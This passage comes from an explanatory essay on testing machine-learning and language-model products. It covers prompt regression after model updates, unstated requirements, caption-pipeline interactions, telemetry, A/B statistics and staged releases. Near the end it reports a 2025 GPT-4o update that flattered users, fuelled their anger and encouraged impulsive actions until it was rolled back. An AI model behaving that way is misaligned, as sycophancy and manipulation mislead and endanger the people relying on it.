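The meaning of the rate depends on the inputs. On real scans, it estimates how often patients would be affected. Random pixels look like static, so a rate measured on them is of little use for predicting what would happen in the clinic. Testers can also run an adversarial search for inputs that break the invariant. This is good for finding examples to study, but the number found per hour may depend more on the quality of the search than on the quality of the model. For some simple models, testers can prove that the invariant holds. For example, a program can inspect a decision tree and confirm that no branch uses the applicant's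 age.

A low violation rate doesn't show that a model is useful. A program that always answers "no cancer" satisfies the cropping invariant perfectly. Fairness invariants have a similar weakness. If swapping an applicant's gender never changes a credit rating, the model doesn't use gender directly, but it may still use other inputs that correlate with it.

### Judging generated text

Kästner describes three approaches to judging outputs such as email summaries, which have no single right answer. The oldest is to measure how similar the output is to a reference answer, either by counting shared words or by using a model to compare meanings. This works poorly when very different answers would be equally good.

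People can also judge the output against criteria set in advance, such as whether a summary is concise and includes the main points. They have to repeat this for every new version of the model, whereas a labelled test set can be reused. Developers often read a handful of outputs, which gives them an impression of quality but little idea of how the model will do on other inputs.

The third approach is to test particular properties of a summary. A few lines of code can measure length, and another language model can check whether two texts mean the same thing. As in behavioural testing, the team lists things that any acceptable summary should do instead of trying to define the perfect one. Kästner's later research on language models relies heavily on such lists.

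### Prompts and model updates

Many developers now prompt another company's language model instead of training their own. The prompted model does the job of a trained classifier, but the company can replace the model at any time. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) studied how such changes affect the detection of toxic comments. They tested five GPT-3.5 models that OpenAI released between March 2022 and September 2023, using four prompts and two datasets, one with 1,000 online comments and one with 174 GitHub discussions. They compared every older model with every newer one.

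Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the comparisons, usually by more than five points. The same update could raise accuracy with one prompt and lower it with another. Between two versions that OpenAI offered under the same name, accuracy on the online comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with a simple instruction, but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% when the prompt also included two examples.

Only 41 of the 1,000 online comments were toxic, so always answering "non-toxic" would have been 95.9% accurate, better than any combination of model and prompt in the study. The researchers report similar results for F1, which a constant answer can't inflate in the same way. The GitHub data were more balanced and showed more about where the models got worse. Toxic discussions made up only 42.5% of that dataset but accounted for 90% of the predictions that went from right to wrong.

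Ma and colleagues conclude that developers need regression tests, which check after each change whether something that used to work has stopped working. Testing each comment separately would raise too many alarms, since 10.9% of predictions went from right to wrong across the updates, and most updates that raised overall accuracy still made some predictions wrong. Because the overall average would miss too much, the researchers recommend testing slices, with an alarm only when a slice's accuracy falls by more than a set amount. The tests must also allow for random variation, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. Checking only the comments on which a model gives varying answers would not be enough, as 63.8% of the lost predictions came when the model was giving the same answer every time.

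A prompt can also leave out things the developer wants. A prompt for a travel adviser may not mention visas, and the model may or may not bring them up. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 plausible requirements, 20 each for giving travel advice, explaining code and describing products. They wrote prompts that each stated ten of a task's 20 requirements, then used scripts and language models to check the outputs against all 20. The language-model checkers agreed with people 95.6% of the time.

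In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement in at least 98% of their outputs. This rate was higher for formatting requirements (70.7%) and lower for ones that apply only in some situations, such as warning about the weather (22.9%). Compliance with unstated requirements was also less stable. After a model update, it fell by more than 20 points for 5.9% of them, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for it.

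Stating every requirement didn't solve the problem. The models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt, but with 19 requirements the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for the smaller Llama 3.3. The researchers got better results from a program that searched for the best subset of requirements to state. On Llama 3.3, the program's prompts were over 40% shorter and met 3.8% more of the requirements on average.

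These percentages come from artificial prompts and models that are now well out of date, and newer models may well handle long prompts better. The study also suggests that developers should keep a full list of requirements and test all of them after every update, including those left out of the prompt, and this advice depends less on the exact numbers. It brings Kästner's comparison with requirements engineering closer to ordinary practice, since the requirements are again sentences that people can read and dispute, although they still cover only what someone thought to write down.

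### When testing is enough

No amount of testing can prove that software has no bugs, but programmers have standard ways to measure how thorough their tests are. The most common is to count how many lines of the program the tests run. Kästner finds no established equivalent for models. Researchers have proposed counting how many of a neural network's units a test set activates, but he doubts that activating more units makes a test set better in practice. Most teams stop testing when they run out of time or money, or when the model seems good enough.

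Kästner suggests asking instead whether the test data represent the target distribution, and whether the tests cover every behaviour and group on the team's list. Neither question can be answered automatically, and the second depends on how complete the list is. A team that never thought of children could test everything on its list and still miss the 300 scans.

For that reason, Kästner also values open-ended searches by outsiders. In red teaming, experts try to make a system misbehave without following a list of requirements. Critics say such exercises favour striking but unrealistic failures and can serve mainly to reassure the public. Kästner accepts that it is hard to say how much assurance the exercises provide, but thinks they are good at uncovering missed requirements. If a radiologist finds that the detector does badly on adolescent girls, the team can add a slice for them and test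 it from then on. When outsiders find few problems that the existing tests don't already cover, that is some evidence that the tests are good.

Studies of projects suggest that many teams' tests miss things that matter. Magalhaes, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Untestable?*, analysed reports by 99 students who had built and released applications based on language models. The students commonly tested their applications by hand, wrote unit tests for the surrounding code and adjusted their prompts. Professional teams may be more systematic. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) looked at 157 open-source projects for AI agents, which use language models to carry out tasks in several steps. Quality checks were common but often covered only parts of an agent's workflow.

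## Testing the whole system and experimenting on live use

A product can fail even if every part of it has passed its own tests. Kästner gives the example of a building with fire control from one vendor and flood control from another. When a fire starts, the fire control turns on the sprinklers. The flood control then detects water on the floor and shuts off the water supply. Both components do what their makers specified. Engineers call this a feature interaction. Once they notice the conflict, they can resolve it by giving fire control priority.

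Interactions between models are harder to trace because there are no rules to check each model's output against. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, contrast this with a tax program in which one component computes income, another computes deductions and a third writes the return. If the return is wrong, a developer can check each component's output against the tax rules and find the faulty one. Fixing it may expose a second bug that the first had hidden, but the developer can find that one the same way.

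### When a better part makes a worse product

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, studied a system that writes captions for photographs, using three models in sequence:

1. A detector lists the objects and activities in the photograph, from a vocabulary of 1,000 words, with a confidence score for each.
2. A language model, which doesn't receive the photograph, turns those words into 500 likely sentences.
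3. A ranker compares the sentences with the photograph and picks one.

An image-captioning system gave the caption "A blender sitting on top of a cake" to a photograph with no blender in it. Three models contributed to the error. The detector listed a blender with a fairly low score, the language model produced an odd sentence about it, and the ranker still picked that sentence.

To find out which model was most worth improving, the researchers paid crowd workers to imitate a better version of each one. The workers corrected the detector's word lists, removed clumsy or nonsensical sentences, and chose the best of the ranker's top ten captions. After each kind of correction, the researchers ran the rest of the system on the corrected output and had workers rate the new captions. The corrections and ratings for 1,000 photographs cost $1,850 in total.

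| What the workers corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Ranker | 73.6% |
| All three models | 86.9% |

Correcting the ranker helped more than correcting the detector, which the system's designers had expected to matter most. Correcting the activities didn't help at all, partly because the language model couldn't always build a sensible sentence from the right verbs (one result was "A woman holding an office"). The drop from 57.8% to 57.1% is too small to mean much, but some captions clearly got worse. For a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer, and the caption put the bear on top of it. With a perfect word list, the new caption described a person wearing glasses and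 holding the bear, because the language model rated a bear in glasses as unlikely.

Most corrections improved the captions on average, but the study shows that a component's own accuracy is a poor guide to how much improving it would help the product. The workers' corrections were close to perfect, so a real upgrade would probably help less.

### Integration, system and acceptance tests

An integration test runs several components together without the rest of the product. Kästner considers these tests especially important for safeguards, and his example is an automatic train door. A vision model detects whether someone is standing in the doorway, and pressure sensors in the door must override the model if it misses a person. A tester can replace the model with a stub, a stand-in program that always reports an empty doorway, then trigger a sensor and check that the door opens again. With the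 real model, the tester might wait a long time for it to miss someone.

Such tests often don't require knowing the right prediction. Suppose a service estimates prices by averaging the answers of three models, as long as at least two respond in time. One test delays a single model and checks that the service still returns a price promptly. Another delays two models and checks that it reports an error.

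A system test checks the complete product against its requirements. A tester would install the train door in a real carriage or a realistic mock-up and step between the doors in different clothes, postures and lighting. Replaying recorded sensor data is easier to automate but, unlike a sufficiently realistic simulation, it can't show how the door's movement changes what the sensors pick up next.

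Acceptance testing validates the product as a whole. The makers of a transcription service might invite people without technical training to try it, and see whether they learn when to distrust a transcript. Kästner advises teams to plan these tests while gathering requirements, so that customers have to say early what evidence would satisfy them.

The monitoring software needs testing too, since a faulty alarm can go unnoticed for months. Some organisations hold fire drills in which they feed false data into the logs and check whether the right person gets an alert.

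### Learning from live use

Testers can't anticipate everything users will do, such as uploading very long recordings to a transcription service or speaking in dialects nobody on the team thought of. Live inputs come from the target distribution by definition, and they can't have leaked into training because they didn't exist when the model was trained. Live use also shows how people react to predictions, and those reactions may have little to do with accuracy. Wu and Kästner (2024), in *Testing in Production*, cite a study of about 150 models at the travel site Booking.com, which found no correlation between a model's improvement on stored data and its improvement in business value. One suggested explanation is that the models were already good enough for most customers, so further accuracy had little effect.

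Live inputs arrive without labels, so the team has to design telemetry that shows whether predictions were right. Kästner's running example is a video-conferencing product that uses a language model to write minutes, list action items and propose follow-up meetings. He describes seven ways to check its output:

| Method | Example | Bias | Cost and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the outcome | See whether a predicted follow-up meeting takes place. | A prediction can cause its own outcome, for instance if the software books the meeting. | Cheap, but may take weeks. |
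| Label a sample | Pay people to find the action items in some transcripts. | Small if the sample is random, though outsiders may misread a meeting. | Expensive to keep up, and strangers read private conversations. |
| Ask users | Ask after one summary in 10,000 whether it was complete. | People who answer may differ from those who don't. | Quick and cheap, but annoying if frequent. |
| Let users complain | Add a button marked "inaccurate". | Errors that nobody reports stay hidden. | Quick and cheap. |
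| Record corrections | Log the changes people make to the minutes. | Some edits don't correct errors, and some errors stay unedited. | Cheap and fairly quick, but the logs contain private text. |
| Observe reactions | See whether hosts go back to writing their own minutes. | People may have other reasons. | Cheap, but habits change slowly. |
| Shadow execution | Compare hidden proposals for follow-up meetings with those that users schedule. | The user's choice isn't always the best one. | Requires running the model unseen, then waiting for the user to act. |

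Corrections look like the most useful of these, since they can supply the right answer as well as reveal a mistake. But a host may edit accurate minutes to add something that two colleagues agreed just after the call, and another host may send out bad minutes without reading them. The team therefore has to define its measure carefully, for example by counting only summaries in which someone changed or deleted a generated sentence within an hour, and leaving out those in which someone only added sentences. The resulting correction rate still can't be compared directly with accuracy on a test set. It is better suited to comparing two versions of the product or following one version over time.

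The product's design affects how much the team can learn. If the software emails the minutes to the host, the company will see few reactions. If it opens them in an editor that links each sentence to the recording, people can check and correct them easily, and the company can log the changes. Kästner accepts that a company may decide not to collect these logs because they would contain excerpts from confidential meetings.

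Teams at Microsoft have had the same difficulty. For *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2024), Nahar, Kästner and colleagues interviewed 26 people there who worked on products with language models, and surveyed others. Few users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, and privacy rules often kept developers from reading conversations. Some teams counted how often the model apologised, or how often users kept the text it produced. Others had a second language model rate conversations that developers weren't allowed to read, though such ratings can be unreliable.

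Simple feedback also doesn't show what went wrong. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners, 17 of whom collected user feedback. One who worked on legal research said a thumbs-down didn't show which of several possible errors had occurred. Another, watching people try a voice assistant, saw users delighted by behaviour the developers considered a bug.

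### An A/B experiment, step by step

Telemetry also lets a company compare two versions of a product on real users. Suppose the conferencing company has a new model for writing minutes and wants to know whether people correct its summaries less often.

1. **Variants.** The developers keep both models available and add a feature flag, a setting that determines which one the software uses for a given person.
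2. **Assignment.** The software assigns people at random but keeps each person in the same group. It can do this by turning the user's ID into a number with a hash function, which always gives the same number for the same ID. If the last two digits are below 10, the user gets the new model, which selects about 10% of users. Everyone in a meeting receives the same minutes, so here it makes sense to assign the hosts.
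3. **Telemetry.** The software records corrections together with the group that each host belongs to.
4. **Statistics.** The team estimates how large a difference could arise by chance.
5. **Stopping.** The team ends the experiment once it has enough data, and either adopts the new model or drops it.

Kästner illustrates the fourth step with 2,158 users in the old group, of whom 15% correct their minutes, and 20 in the new group, of whom 10% do. That looks like a one-third reduction in corrections. But 10% of 20 is two people, and at the old rate one would expect three. Even if the new model made no difference, two or fewer of the 20 would correct their minutes about 40% of the time. The standard error of the difference leads to the same conclusion:

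√(0.15 × 0.85 / 2,158 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 20) ≈ 0.068

The observed difference of 5 percentage points is smaller than its standard error of about 6.8 points, so the experiment doesn't show whether there is a real difference. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the small group.

A team can work out beforehand how many users it needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 15% to 10%, with the usual two-sided 5% significance level, each group needs about

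(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.05² ≈ 680 users.

As the old group already has 2,158 users, roughly 400 in the new one would be enough. Smaller effects require far more users. Detecting a fall from 15% to 14% would take about 19,500 per group, so large companies can detect improvements that a start-up can't.

Many practitioners run an experiment for at least a week, because behaviour varies between weekdays and weekends and people may edit more while the feature is new. Kästner also observes that they often continue until the result is statistically significant. Stopping at the first significant result makes a false finding more likely. If two models are equally good and a team checks this way after each of ten equal batches of users, it will find a false difference about 19% of the time instead of 5%. The team should fix the sample size in advance or use a statistical method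 designed for repeated checks.

A significant result still needs interpreting. Corrections would also fall if the new minutes were so long that people stopped reading them.

Experiments can find improvements that developers overlook. Someone at Microsoft suggested showing more text in ad links on the search engine Bing, but nobody acted on the idea for over six months. When a developer tested it, revenue rose so fast that an alarm went off within two hours. The change raised revenue by 12%, or about $100 million a year in the United States, without hurting the company's measures of user experience. It was one of thousands of experiments that year, and only a few had strong effects.

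### Canary and shadow releases

An A/B experiment tests whether a change is an improvement. A canary release uses much the same infrastructure to limit the damage if a change the company already intends to make goes wrong. The company might first give a new version to its own staff, volunteer testers, and fewer than 1% of ordinary users. If errors or complaints increase, the software automatically returns everyone to the old version. If not, the company expands the release to 5%, then 20%, then everyone. All the Microsoft teams that Nahar and colleagues interviewed released their products in stages like this. But the first users are often employees, whose meetings may differ from those at a hospital or a school.

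In a shadow release, the old and new models both process live inputs, but users see only the old model's output. The company can see how fast and stable the new model is under real load without exposing users to its mistakes. However, it pays to run two models, and when they disagree it still has to find out which one was right. It also doesn't learn how users would react to the new output. For a self-driving car, where one mistake could kill someone, Kästner considers shadow execution more suitable than trying the software on a few passengers.

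A canary release protects users only from problems that the company measures. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. The update had done well on stored test data, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it, although some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off. Once released, the model flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Four days later, OpenAI began restoring the old version. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it acknowledged that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to detect this behaviour. A slower release would have exposed fewer people, but the same signals would still have given OpenAI reason to continue.

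The case also resembles the caption study. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, and suspected that together they had made the model more prone to flattery. One of the changes used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward in training.

### Experimenting on people

Kästner recommends experiments on live products but has ethical reservations about them. Companies rarely ask users for consent, and at most mention the practice in a vague privacy policy. Academic researchers must follow ethics rules that don't bind companies in the same way. A failed experiment can also hurt people. If a new model records the wrong decision in meeting minutes, someone may act on it before the company ends the test.

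A successful experiment can also do harm. If a company judges each version by clicks or time spent, it will tend to keep designs that exploit people's weaknesses, such as endless scrolling or posts that provoke outrage. Kästner advises companies to measure whether users achieve their own goals, to expose as few people as possible to experiments, and to have someone review experiments for ethics and safety even where the law doesn't require it. These precautions reduce the harm, but users still haven't consented to the experiments.

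### Bugs that the average conceals

In a 2025 keynote at a software-testing conference, *Repurposing automated testing for ML software development and deployment*, Atif Memon of Apple raised a different objection, that the online metrics from A/B experiments don't directly expose the bugs users encounter. Suppose the new model lowers the correction rate from 15% to 10% but assigns tasks to the wrong person whenever two people in a meeting share a first name. The experiment would count as a success, and its result wouldn't reveal the bug.

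Memon proposes running many automatically obtained system tests, each with a way to tell whether the result is right. Developers can then identify "defect classes", groups of inputs on which the product does measurably worse, and start fixing them early in development.

Kästner's other tests answer part of the objection. Testing separately on meetings where people share a first name would reveal the problem, and so might a behavioural test with invented transcripts. A complaint button could bring in real examples. But someone has to suspect the problem or notice it in use, whereas Memon's method searches for weak spots systematically. That method requires a way to recognise right answers automatically, which is difficult for summaries. An A/B experiment can show a company which version to prefer overall, but the company needs these other tests to find out what is wrong with that version.

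Finding a bug doesn't always show how to fix it, as with the blender caption. Practitioners told van der Maden and colleagues that they often couldn't tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the retrieved documents or the model itself.

### What teams test in practice

Evidence from real products suggests that many teams do little of this. For *The Product Beyond the Model* (2023), Nahar, Zhang, Kästner and colleagues found 262 finished products on GitHub that contain machine learning and studied 30 of them closely, spending 10 to 15 hours on each.

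| Practice | Products out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Tests of ordinary software functions | 23 |
| Tests of the model | 8 |
| Checks of the data | 2 |
| Monitoring of the model in use | 1 |

In three of the eight products with model tests, the tests worked like ordinary unit tests, requiring particular predictions to match expected values. In 21 of the 30 products, the software used the model's predictions without further processing, so it had no safeguard like the one that protects train passengers. The lack of a safeguard is less worrying because most of the products only displayed predictions and left people to decide what to do.

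The researchers warn against generalising from 30 products, which they chose partly for size and popularity. They could see only public files, so some developers may have tested their models elsewhere. Thirteen of the products had a single main contributor. The researchers also suspect that open-source developers avoid telemetry because they worry about privacy and lack central servers to collect it.

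Microsoft has far more resources, but its teams also found it hard to test whole products. In the survey for *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, 38.2% of respondents had tried automated tests of a complete product, and 36.7% had used A/B experiments to compare changes such as new prompts. Fewer than 3% of the people invited to take the survey responded, so the true shares could be quite different. The interviews suggest that whole-product testing got less attention partly because testing models and prompts was so new and demanding.
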